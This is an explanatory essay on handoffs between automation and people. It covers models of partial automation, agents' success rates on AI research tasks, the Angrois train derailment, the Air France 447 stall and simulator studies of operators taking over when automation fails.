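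As in the chaining model, a company can't decide about each task separately. Automating one task changes the value of automating another, so the company may do best to adopt several machines at once or none. Here, however, the worker's time links the tasks, so they don't have to be next to each other in the workflow. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks that still need a person become more valuable. They therefore think that forecasts which add up the automatable tasks in a job will overstate how many workers lose their jobs.

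In the chaining model, a failed attempt takes time but doesn't affect the finished product. In the O-ring model, weak work at one step lowers the quality of the finished product, which is closer to what happens when a checker misses an error. The gain in the example depends on the worker spending the freed time on the remaining tasks. If the employer fills that time with more cases instead, the machine does its task at a quality of 0.7, the worker's two tasks stay at 0.8, and overall quality falls to 0.45.

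### Uneven success in AI research

Both models matter most when AI is good at some steps and poor at others nearby. Morris, Altman and colleagues call an AI model "jagged" if it performs like an expert on many difficult tasks but fails at others that most people find simple (*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", offers evidence from the company's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates. They give the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

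| Research task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents between March and October, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The gap between monitoring and writing code is more useful here because it comes from one period at one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overstates the gap by saying the agents failed 75% of the coding tasks, since that figure includes any task an agent finished after a person stepped in.

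AI can save time on a task even when its success rate is low. By Demirer and colleagues' formula, a single AI step saves time whenever one request and check takes less than *q* times as long as doing the work by hand, where *q* is the success rate. For a three-hour coding task with a 25% success rate, the request and check must take less than 45 minutes. For a three-hour monitoring task at 79%, the limit is about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Whether the coding task goes to AI therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone can review the code, and code reviewers are already under strain.

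The formula is probably too optimistic about repeated attempts. It assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, whereas OpenAI's figures are averages over different tasks. A 25% average could mean that agents succeed on a quarter of the tasks nearly every time and on the rest almost never. Retrying would then achieve little, and a person would have to take over most of the tasks after the agent had failed. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. If agents finish the easier tasks, the 46% they complete may contain much less than 46% of the work.

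The formula counts only human labour, but each attempt also costs money. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At such prices, a company may return a step to a person even when that person has time to check another attempt.

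## The Santiago de Compostela train crash: automatic braking that did not cover the curve

Factors other than cost also decide where automation stops. On the railway from Ourense to Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, a decision about track gauge and a rule about signals led engineers to end the automatic speed control about four kilometres before a sharp curve at Angrois. On 24 July 2013 a passenger train entered the curve at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing 80 people and injuring more than 140.

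The state railway company Renfe ran the train, and Adif, a separate state body, managed the track. The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013*, published in May 2014, gives the most detailed account of the crash.

### A phone call before the curve

Francisco Garzón took over the train at Ourense and left at 20:05, four minutes late. For most of the route he kept close to 200 km/h, the maximum for this train. At the Angrois curve the limit dropped to 80 km/h. His timetable showed the lower limit, but no trackside sign warned of it in advance, and the marker for it stood 45 metres inside the curve. Drivers chose for themselves where to brake. Garzón, who had driven the line 59 times, told the court that he used a signal 3.6 km before the curve as his cue.

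That evening the train manager rang to ask whether the train would fit on a particular track at Puentedeume, a station well beyond Santiago. He wanted to spare a family a walk across the rails. The train's recorder and the positions along the line give this sequence:

| Time | Distance to the curve | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:39:15 | 5.9 km | 199 km/h | The conversation begins |
| 20:39:58 | 3.6 km | About 200 km/h | The train passes Garzón's usual braking cue |
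| 20:40:55 | 0.4 km | 195 km/h | He speaks for the last time on the call |
| 20:40:59 | 0.2 km | 195 km/h | He applies the emergency brake |
| 20:41:06 | 185 m into the curve | 179 km/h | The train derails |

The brakes worked as designed, but Garzón applied them only 219 metres before the curve. Slowing from 200 to 80 km/h would have taken about 1.3 km at the deceleration the recorder measured, including the distance travelled in the three seconds before the brakes took hold. The signals also worked, and were green because the track ahead was clear.

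Throughout the call Garzón kept pressing the "dead man's" pedal, a device that stops the train if the driver is incapacitated. He told the court that drivers press it without realising, much like the log-keeping operators Bainbridge described. Pressing the pedal showed only that he was conscious, not whether he knew where he was.

### Two protection systems with separate gaps

Spain's newer high-speed lines use the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), whose train-control component is called ETCS. Transmitters between the rails, called balises, send the train the speed limits ahead. An onboard computer continuously compares the train's speed with these limits and brakes if the driver is going too fast, so it can slow the train before a lower limit begins.

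**ASFA**, an older Spanish system, mainly repeats signals in the cab. It brakes if the driver does not respond correctly to a warning signal or passes a red one. The digital version on this train also checked the train's speed against a general maximum, and twice that evening it sounded an alarm when the train exceeded 201 km/h. It had no information about the curve, because Adif's rules required ASFA balises at signals, level crossings and temporary speed limits, but not at permanent limits.

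ERTMS ended 4.2 km before the curve, although the original plan had extended it into Santiago station. In 2010 the planners decided to build the line to the wider Iberian gauge, which the rest of the Galician network used, so that trains would not have to change gauge twice in 90 km. This allowed the new line to join older tracks outside Santiago, where the station's signalling system controlled traffic with ASFA. Adif's rules required the change from ERTMS to ASFA to come before a caution signal, so the engineers located it by the position of the signals rather than by where trains had to slow down. They placed it 550 metres before the caution signal that Garzón used as his braking cue.

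A separate problem was that the train's on-board software, made by Bombardier, was not fully compatible with the track equipment, made by Thales. Trains leaving Ourense could miss the first balises and then travel a fifth of the line without protection from either ERTMS or ASFA. Renfe introduced this type of train, the Class 730, on the line in June 2012 and ran it with ERTMS for only a week. On 23 June Renfe asked to run the trains on ASFA alone, and Adif agreed two days later. Bombardier supplied new software in November, and trials went well until April 2013, but a train could still miss a balise. The Class 730 was still running without ERTMS on this line in March 2014.

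Bustos (2026) gives a less favourable account in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, saying that the faults caused unwanted stops and delays and that Renfe put punctuality first. Both motives may have played a part. Running on ASFA was safer than having no protection for a fifth of the route, but that does not explain why a temporary solution lasted more than a year.

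Closing only one of the gaps would not have made ERTMS slow the train for the curve:

| ERTMS on the track | ERTMS on the train | Who or what had to slow the train |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the curve | Off | The driver (the actual situation) |
| Ends before the curve | On | The driver, after confirming the changeover |
| Covers the curve | Off | The driver |
| Covers the curve | On | ERTMS, if the driver did not |

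Some experts at the trial blurred this distinction. Bustos quotes a court expert, César Mariñas Dávila, as saying that the accident would not have happened if ERTMS had been active as far as km 88, beyond the curve. This is the case in the last row. Two specialists from Cedex, a state engineering research centre, said that disconnecting ERTMS had increased the risk "a millionfold" and that the system would have stopped the train in time. On the line as built, however, a train with working ERTMS could still have continued at 200 km/h on ASFA after the changeover.

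If the on-board equipment had been working, it might have helped in another way. About half a minute into the call, Garzón would have had to press a button to confirm that the train was leaving ERTMS, or the brakes would have come on until he did. The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission thought this could in theory have drawn his attention back to driving. It might not have, because eight seconds into the call he had pressed a button to acknowledge a section without electric power and carried on talking.

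Installing a warning sign or an ASFA balise before the curve would not have required longer ERTMS coverage or new software. Rail Technology Magazine's *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high speed derailment* treats the lack of an alert and the lack of automatic braking as separate gaps in protection, and estimates that an alert would have given the driver 4 km to slow down.

### How the risk came to rest on the driver

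Before a new line opens, its builders compile a safety case, the documents meant to show that the equipment is safe. If the equipment cannot control a risk, they may "export" it to someone outside the system. The safety case for this line's signalling noted that trains on ASFA had to obey the table of maximum speeds, and exported that risk to the driver. Ineco, a state-owned engineering company acting as independent assessor, listed the same risk but did not say who was to bear it.

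This handoff was made on paper, without the explicit acceptance that AHRQ asks of a receiver. Drivers accepted the risk only in that the rules already obliged them to keep to speed limits. Nobody had to show that a driver could do so at this curve on every trip without a reminder.

The safety file was split into three parts, which made the danger harder to see. One part covered the long, fast approach and ended 40 metres before the curve, and another part covered the curve. The commission later recommended that risk assessments cover a train's whole journey along a line, including the connection to the existing network.

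According to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024), contractors had identified the curve as a possible derailment site and recommended ERTMS there before the line opened. Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's director of traffic safety, nevertheless signed the safety certificate on 7 December 2011. The ministry authorised the line on 9 December, and trains began running on 10 December.

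On 26 December a senior driver at Renfe emailed his manager a report on two problems. The changeover from ERTMS to ASFA could trigger an emergency response if a driver had not slowed to 200 km/h early enough. Further on, the limit fell abruptly to 80 km/h with no advance sign and no ERTMS cover. He suggested permanent signs.

Renfe passed the changeover problem to Adif, which imposed a temporary speed limit, and in March 2012 a working group recorded the matter as closed. The warning about the curve was in the same document, but the investigators found no record that it reached Adif. At least nine people at Renfe were in a position to know of the warning. The senior driver and his manager decided that the speed change complied with the rules and gave drivers extra training to deal with it. The group that received the report normally discussed train maintenance, which may be why it took up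 only the problem that affected how the equipment worked.

Inspectors did not raise the matter again. Renfe staff rode on 127 journeys between Ourense and Santiago, and Adif carried out eight cab inspections, but neither recorded a fault in the track near the curve. No rule required a warning sign or balise there, so the lack of one did not count as a fault.

### The dispute over the investigation

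The commission concluded that excessive speed caused the accident and that the phone call contributed. It did not list the missing protection as a cause, although it recommended signs, balises and better risk assessment. In *controversial Accident Report*, Echarte (2016), a railway safety engineer, criticises the report for lacking an explicit analysis linking causes, consequences and recommendations. He found the same weakness in British and French reports.

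In 2016 the European Railway Agency raised the more serious objection that Spain had not investigated the accident independently, as European law required, and that the involvement of Adif and Renfe broke conflict-of-interest rules, according to Railway Technology. Global Railway Review adds that Ineco's staff also took part. Railway Pro's *Spain* reports that the agency suggested a new inquiry.

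The commission, known by its Spanish initials as CIAF, replied that Adif and Renfe had only supplied reports and information, and that two Ineco employees had given administrative support but had no part in its decisions (CIAF, 2016). It also pointed out that the agency had held the report for almost two years before objecting, that the agency's own experts had called the commission independent in a 2015 evaluation, and that the European Commission had closed its case against Spain.

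This reply is hard to reconcile with the 2014 report, which lists the safety directors of Adif and Renfe as members of the investigating team. Adif's safety directorate had certified the line, and Ineco had assessed the signalling. Even if none of them influenced the conclusions, they helped examine a system that their own organisations had approved. The measurements of speed, braking and position come from recorders, so this objection applies less to them than to the choice of what to call a cause. In January 2026 a lawyer for the victims was still demanding a commission with no members who had worked for Renfe (Ara, 2026).

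### The convictions of 2024 and the appeal of 2026

In July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both Garzón and Cortabitarte, sentencing each to two and a half years in prison and barring them from their professions for a further four and a half. According to Railvolution's account of the judgment, she found Garzón seriously negligent because he knew the route and let the call distract him until he lost his bearings, when it could have waited until the train stopped at Santiago. She also found that Cortabitarte, whose job was to guarantee safe operation, had certified the line without assessing the risk at the curve, and so left control of the speed entirely to the driver.

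On 23 January 2026 the Provincial Court of A Coruña cleared Cortabitarte and upheld Garzón's sentence. The vote was two to one, with Marta Canales Gantes dissenting, according to a longer account by Bustos. His article from three days earlier, *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash* (2026), calls the decision unanimous but also mentions a dissenting opinion.

The majority gave three main reasons:

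- No clear Spanish or European rule in 2011 required an additional risk study. Under the standards of the time, leaving the risk with the driver was acceptable.
- Criminal law requires near-certainty about causes, and the prosecution had not proved that a risk study would have led to working ERTMS and prevented the crash.
- The court had to judge the decisions by what people knew in 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

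Canales Gantes argued that European railway standards did require a risk evaluation before the line opened. She said Cortabitarte had signed the certificate without checking compliance and had later authorised the disconnection of ERTMS. Without the evaluation, she argued, the whole burden had fallen on the driver.

The 2014 report partly supports each side. It found no regulation on when a change of maximum speed needed a sign, which favours the majority. It also states that European safety standards were mandatory for the new signalling, as the dissent maintained. The signalling had a risk assessment, but it left others to manage the danger at the curve instead of reducing it. The judges therefore disagreed about whether Adif had a duty to go further.

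The majority's point about causation is stronger for ERTMS than for signs and balises, because a study would have had to lead to both longer ERTMS coverage and working equipment on the train. The investigators recommended signs and balises within a week of the crash, and Adif began installing them a fortnight later. That speed shows that the remedy was simple, but not that anyone would have adopted it before the crash killed 80 people. Lawyers also argued about causation in the French trials over the loss of Air France Flight 447.

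The claim about hindsight also has a weakness, because the commission had already investigated six derailments since 2008 in which trains took curves too fast. The curves had signs but no ASFA balises. In one of the derailments, at Medina del Campo, a passenger train was travelling at 151 km/h where the limit was 90. By 2011 it was well known that a driver might miss a speed limit, even if no train had yet derailed at Angrois.

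The ruling is final, according to Bustos. Renfe remains liable for damages, and its insurer must pay more than €22 million. Garzón has not gone to prison so far. On 15 October 2026 a judge suspended the start of his sentence (elDiario.es, *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026) until the government decides on a request for a pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026).

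### Whether the driver was a moral crumple zone

Garzón is the only person whose conviction stands, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but he had more control over the train than the term implies. No machine misled him or took a decision out of his hands. The brakes responded to him, he knew the speed limit, and he could have ended the call sooner. He said he had to answer because the train might be on fire, but that does not explain why he kept talking for 100 seconds about a platform.

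But he had no control over what would happen if he made a mistake. Other people decided where ERTMS ended, whether the train could use it, and whether the curve had a sign or a balise. Drivers make occasional errors over thousands of trips, and at Angrois a lapse of less than two minutes led to 80 deaths. Garzón told the control centre after the crash that he had warned a safety official about the curve. The investigators confirmed the other driver's written warning, but did not report finding a record of Garzón's.

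Elish's term therefore fits how the courts finally assigned criminal blame better than it fits Garzón's conduct. He was negligent, but he was also the last safeguard in a system that others had designed and approved. The acquittal does not show that the system was sound, because a criminal court decides only whether the prosecution has proved a particular person's guilt.

### What changed on the line

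On 13 August 2013 Adif put up signs on the approach to Angrois. On the track where the train had derailed, these lowered the limit in stages, first to 160 km/h and then to 30. Signs on the other track gave advance warning of the 80 km/h limit. Adif also installed an ASFA balise on each track, so the system already on board the trains could respond to the speed limit.

Adif then searched the rest of its network and found 375 places with a significant change of speed. By March 2014 it had installed signs and balises at 122 of them, all on high-speed lines or on conventional lines with limits above 160 km/h. In February 2014 Renfe banned drivers and the staff who deal with them from using mobile phones except in an emergency or when other communications failed.

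## Air France 447: an autopilot hands over in the middle of a flight

An autopilot can disconnect anywhere, and an alarm may be the first sign of it, whereas drivers at Angrois knew the fixed point where automatic speed control ended. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris by night, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure the aircraft's speed. Within a minute of taking over, the two co-pilots at the controls had flown into a **stall**, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

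The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its two recorders, which a search team raised from a depth of 3,900 metres in May 2011.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The flight was long enough to need a third pilot, so that each could rest. When the autopilot disconnected, the captain was out of the cockpit on his break. The younger co-pilot, in the right-hand seat, was flying, and the other, in the left-hand seat, was monitoring the flight.

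| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The flying pilot moves his stick left and back, which raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11° above the horizon |
| About 02:10:30 | 37,000 ft | The monitoring pilot asks his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose, but the climb continues |
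| 02:10:51 | 37,500 ft | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
| From about 02:11:06 | 38,000 ft | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft reaches its highest point and starts to fall |
| 02:11:42 | 35,000 ft | The captain returns. The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 ft a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | Below 31,500 ft | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns |
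| 02:13:47 | Below 10,000 ft | Both co-pilots move their sticks at once. The flying pilot tells the other to take the controls |
| 02:14:28 | Sea level | The aircraft hits the water with its nose 16° up |

The fault that made the pilots take over was brief. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and recovered about 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The standby display was wrong for 54 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds.

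The aircraft did not need a large correction. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the flying pilot's stick movements, and the aircraft rolled gradually to the left while its height and nose angle changed little. On the actual flight, the aircraft lost its speed because it climbed.

### What the cockpit showed about the takeover

The A330 has three independent systems for measuring speed, each with its own probe. The flight computers compare the readings and reject those that differ too much. When they rejected the speeds on Flight 447, several kinds of automation stopped or changed within about five seconds.

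In normal operation, an A330's flight control computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without reliable airspeed readings, the controls switch to a mode called **alternate law**, which removes most of this protection.

| Change | What the crew could see or hear | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot off | A red message, a warning light and an alarm like a cavalry charge | The reason |
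| Autothrust off, with thrust fixed at its last setting | Amber messages and a repeated chime | Any sign that this thrust was too low for level flight |
| Flight controls in alternate law | A message that protections were lost | Which protections remained |
| Speeds unreliable | Falling speeds and a small red flag beside the speed scale | A message that the computers had rejected the speeds |

The computers had a check specifically for blocked probes, and it worked, but the crew received only a list of its consequences. Several of these messages replaced one another on a screen with room for seven lines. One line gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

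The missing message mattered because pilots had a procedure for unreliable speeds. They were to switch off the remaining automation and set a known nose angle and thrust, which would keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. Both co-pilots noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. The emergency version of Air France's procedure applied only if the conduct of the flight was "dangerously affected", which pilots tended to associate with the risk of hitting the ground.

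Alternate law also changed how the aircraft responded to the stick. Sideways movements now acted directly on the control surfaces, while forward and backward movements worked much as before. The flying pilot at first over-corrected the roll, moving the stick almost from one side to the other. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed drops. In this mode the A330 gave no such cue, and its tailplane trimmed itself further nose-up as the pilot kept pulling.

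The **flight director** is a pair of green bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer. The autopilot and autothrust stayed off until someone re-engaged them, but the bars disappeared and returned several times on their own. Before the fault, they had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. When they reappeared at 02:10:26, they were set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 02:10:42 to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Only a line of abbreviations on the display showed the change. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him level. The recorders don't show where he was looking, so this is an inference from his stick movements.

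### Why the stall warning stopped when the stall got worse

A wing stalls when its **angle of attack**, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too large. Sensors on the A330 measured this angle, but no display showed it to the pilots. A synthetic voice called "Stall, stall" when the highest valid reading passed a threshold. The threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster, and in cruise the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5° below it.

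The stall warning's threshold depended on the same airspeed readings that had just failed. The voice warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, each time for less than a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" It should have lasted longer, but all three probes were probably iced, so the system raised the threshold to an angle of attack of about 10°, the setting for a much slower aircraft, and the warning cut off.

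A second rule later silenced the stall warning. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the system treated every angle-of-attack reading as invalid and could not give a warning. The designers meant the rule to prevent false alarms, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work. They had not provided for an aircraft falling with an angle of attack above 40°, at which the speed probes measured very low speeds.

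By then, lowering the nose to recover raised the measured speed, which made the readings valid and set off the stall warning, while raising the nose silenced it. After 02:11:45 the warning started again ten times, and at least twice the flying pilot responded by pulling back.

This reversal cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By the time the warning stopped, the aircraft may have been beyond recovery. But the reversal made the situation much harder for the captain to understand when he entered the cockpit.

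The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds. The marks on the speed scale that normally show an approaching stall had disappeared when the aircraft's computers rejected the speed readings. The aircraft was also shaking, which on an A330 happens only near a stall, but the pilots' training material linked shaking with excessive speed as well. The flying pilot seems to have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed. Fifty-one seconds after the warning began he said, "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

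### The captain's departure and return

Ten minutes before the autopilot handed control to the pilots, the captain had handed over to a co-pilot so that he could take a break. Air France required a captain going on a break to name a replacement, confirm who would do what and say when to call him back. Before the other co-pilot had arrived, the captain asked the younger one whether he held the right licence, which implied that he was leaving him in charge.

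The younger co-pilot then briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the cloud, the radio contacts and the reason they could not climb, while the captain listened. The BEA judged that the briefing conveyed the necessary information. But the captain left no plan for the storm belt ahead, although the younger co-pilot had raised it several times and wanted to fly higher. Waiting until they had crossed it would have delayed the captain's break by about fifteen minutes.

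Authority was also unclear. The co-pilot in charge had 807 hours on the A330 and A340. His colleague, the monitoring pilot, had 4,479 hours and a management post at the airline's operations centre, and he gradually took the lead without anyone saying so. At 02:11:37, after the autopilot had disconnected, the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking over the controls, but the co-pilot in charge took them back almost at once without a word.

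The BEA concluded that the captain's vague handover added to the younger pilot's anxiety and left two co-pilots to share command, which the airline had not trained them to do. But it found no flaw in the handover that, if corrected, would have changed what followed.

The captain's return was a worse handoff because there was no time to brief him. His colleagues said that they had lost control and had "tried everything". The altimeter showed about the same height as when he had left, so he could not tell from it that the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet and fallen back. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival. His fresh view was little help because he had seen none of the events that would have explained the readings in front of him.

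### Startle, training, design and coordination

Other crews had faced the same fault. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases on A330s and A340s in which speed readings failed in cruise:

| | 13 earlier cases | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | All 13 | Yes |
| Crew used the unreliable-speed procedure | None | No |
| Stall warning sounded | 9 | Yes |
| Longest continuous loss of a speed reading | 3 min 20 s | About 1 min |
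| Change in altitude | Within about 1,000 ft, apart from deliberate descents | Climbed 3,000 ft, then stalled |

The comparison rules out some simple explanations for the crash. Like Flight 447's crew, other crews commonly ignored the procedure, and many that heard a stall warning thought it was false. The fault on Flight 447 also did not last unusually long. Its crew differed from the others by climbing steeply. The sample is limited because it includes only flights that survived and some recordings were incomplete, but it shows that the A330's design did not by itself make a crash likely.

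Startle is a good explanation for the flying pilot's reaction in the first few seconds, because the autopilot disconnected at night, in turbulence, when he was already worried about the weather. But it doesn't explain why he kept pulling back on the stick for most of a minute. In a similar case in 2003, on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. But they pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA considered several reasons why the Air France pilot kept pulling, including his earlier wish to climb and his preoccupation with the roll, but could not settle on one.

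Gaps in training explain more of what came next. All three pilots had practised unreliable speeds in a simulator during the previous training season, but not at high altitude or with a flood of messages. They had practised approaching a stall at around 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew that the warning was coming. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at cruising height, where the autopilot normally did the flying. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of gap in 1983. The flying pilot may have been drawing on low-altitude training. Full thrust with the nose about 12.5° up was the response to a stall warning just after take-off, but at 38,000 feet the engines had too little power for it to work.

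The crew lost their best chance to recover because they coordinated poorly. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb about twenty seconds before the continuous stall warning and asked his colleague to descend. The BEA considered his requests imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The nose came down a little, and he went back to looking for the fault. He switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data, which unintentionally kept it wrong for longer, and then concentrated on calling the captain. Cockpit design also contributed, because on an Airbus neither pilot can easily see how the other is moving his stick.

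The BEA lists these factors together without ranking them. The evidence fits a sequence of causes better than a single one: surprise set off the climb, lack of practice let it continue, and the displays and alarms gave neither pilot a clear reason to stop it. Better information would have been the most dependable remedy because it would have helped even a startled crew with poor teamwork.

Regulators had also accepted that speed readings might fail, on the untested assumption that pilots would diagnose the fault and apply the procedure. Reports from airlines led to work on better probes, but nobody noticed from the reports that crews were not using the procedure.

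### What changed by 2012

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. Those that concern the takeover went mainly to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA):

| Subject | What the BEA recommended | Changes it listed by July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flying | Regular practice of stalls, including at high altitude | Air France added simulator sessions in 2009, and Airbus advised airlines to do the same |
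| Relief captain | Stricter criteria for the role | From 2010, Air France's relief pilot sits on the left and monitors |
| Speed probes | Tests that reflect real conditions at high altitude | EASA banned one type of probe and proposed new standards |
| Flight director | A review of its automatic return and of what it shows during a stall warning | None |
| Stall warning | A review of its silence at low speeds, and study of a visual signal | None |
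| Rejected speeds | Study of a dedicated warning | None |
| Angle of attack | Study of a display for pilots | None |

The airline and regulators had acted first on probes, training and crew rules. Most of the design proposals were new in July 2012, so it is not surprising that nobody had acted on them by then, but the proposal to display the angle of attack was already a year old.

EASA also addressed the handoff from the crew back to the autopilot. In some of the 13 earlier cases, crews had re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot using false speeds could pitch the aircraft sharply. In December 2010 EASA told crews to re-engage it only after the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds.

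### Acquittal in 2023, conviction in 2026

French courts took longer to decide who was legally responsible for the crash. In April 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had been imprudent, but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between their imprudence and the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Spanish judges who cleared Cortabitarte used a similar argument.

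The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals of Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* says the court considered that the companies could have prevented the disaster by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training.

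The technical findings support much of this. Air France and Airbus knew about the icing, and Air France had fitted improved probes to the first of its aircraft only two days before the crash. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the BEA's account, which includes the pilots' control inputs in the chain of events. But the bureau investigates to improve safety, not to assign blame, and a court can find that pilots made errors without holding them responsible for being unprepared. The result is the reverse of the one in Spain, where only the driver's conviction stands.

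The appeal ruling may not be the last. Airbus said it planned to challenge the ruling, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), and Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026) reports that Air France announced the same plan.

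## Simulator experiments on taking over from automation

A crash investigation can show how a takeover failed, but not whether the same people would have done better with less automation. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and then making the automation fail. On average, people cope worse with the failure when more of the task had been automated. Most of this evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks, and specialists disagree about how far it applies to pilots and plant operators.

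### Passive processing in a navigation task

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris published an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses specialist knowledge to recommend decisions. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the students kept over those decisions. When the expert system failed, the students had to decide alone.

People with lower situation awareness made slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who accept a recommended route can skip comparing the alternatives, which they would have to do to work out a route themselves. The students had no second task to distract them, which makes this explanation more plausible. It also suggests that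 telling people to watch the automation more closely would only partly help, because they could watch attentively without working anything out.

### What 18 experiments found together

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments found that more automation brings better results while it works and worse results when it fails. Three of the researchers later defended this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They call the pattern the **lumberjack effect**, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

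To compare machines, the group divided work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the refund example, the stages would be looking up the order, comparing it with the returns policy, recommending a refund and paying it. A machine counts as more automated if it takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

For each experiment, the group calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A value of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

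| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results behind these averages differed a lot. Only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure found that more automation made it worse. Contrary to the overall trend, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, found that people with more automation had better situation awareness but reported a higher workload. The correlations also show only the direction and consistency of an effect, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that performance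 fell by a third.

The decline was steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, possibly because people who still choose the action have to keep thinking about what the situation requires. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is an average of two results. The group also found the boundary while searching the data for explanations, so it is more a promising hypothesis than an established threshold.

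More automation can still be the better choice even if it makes takeovers worse. Suppose a more automated system saves one minute on each routine case and fails once in 1,000 cases. It saves time overall as long as each failure adds less than 999 minutes. A shop might accept that trade when processing refunds, but an airline could not if one bad takeover might destroy an aircraft.

### The dispute over professional operators

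In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, challenged the use of such findings in complex workplaces. They had spent years running realistic simulator studies of process control, and found that the standard models predicted little of what happened. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and added early results from their own study of nuclear plant operators:

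| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Military personnel, task outside their expertise | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | 0 | Not measured | +1 |

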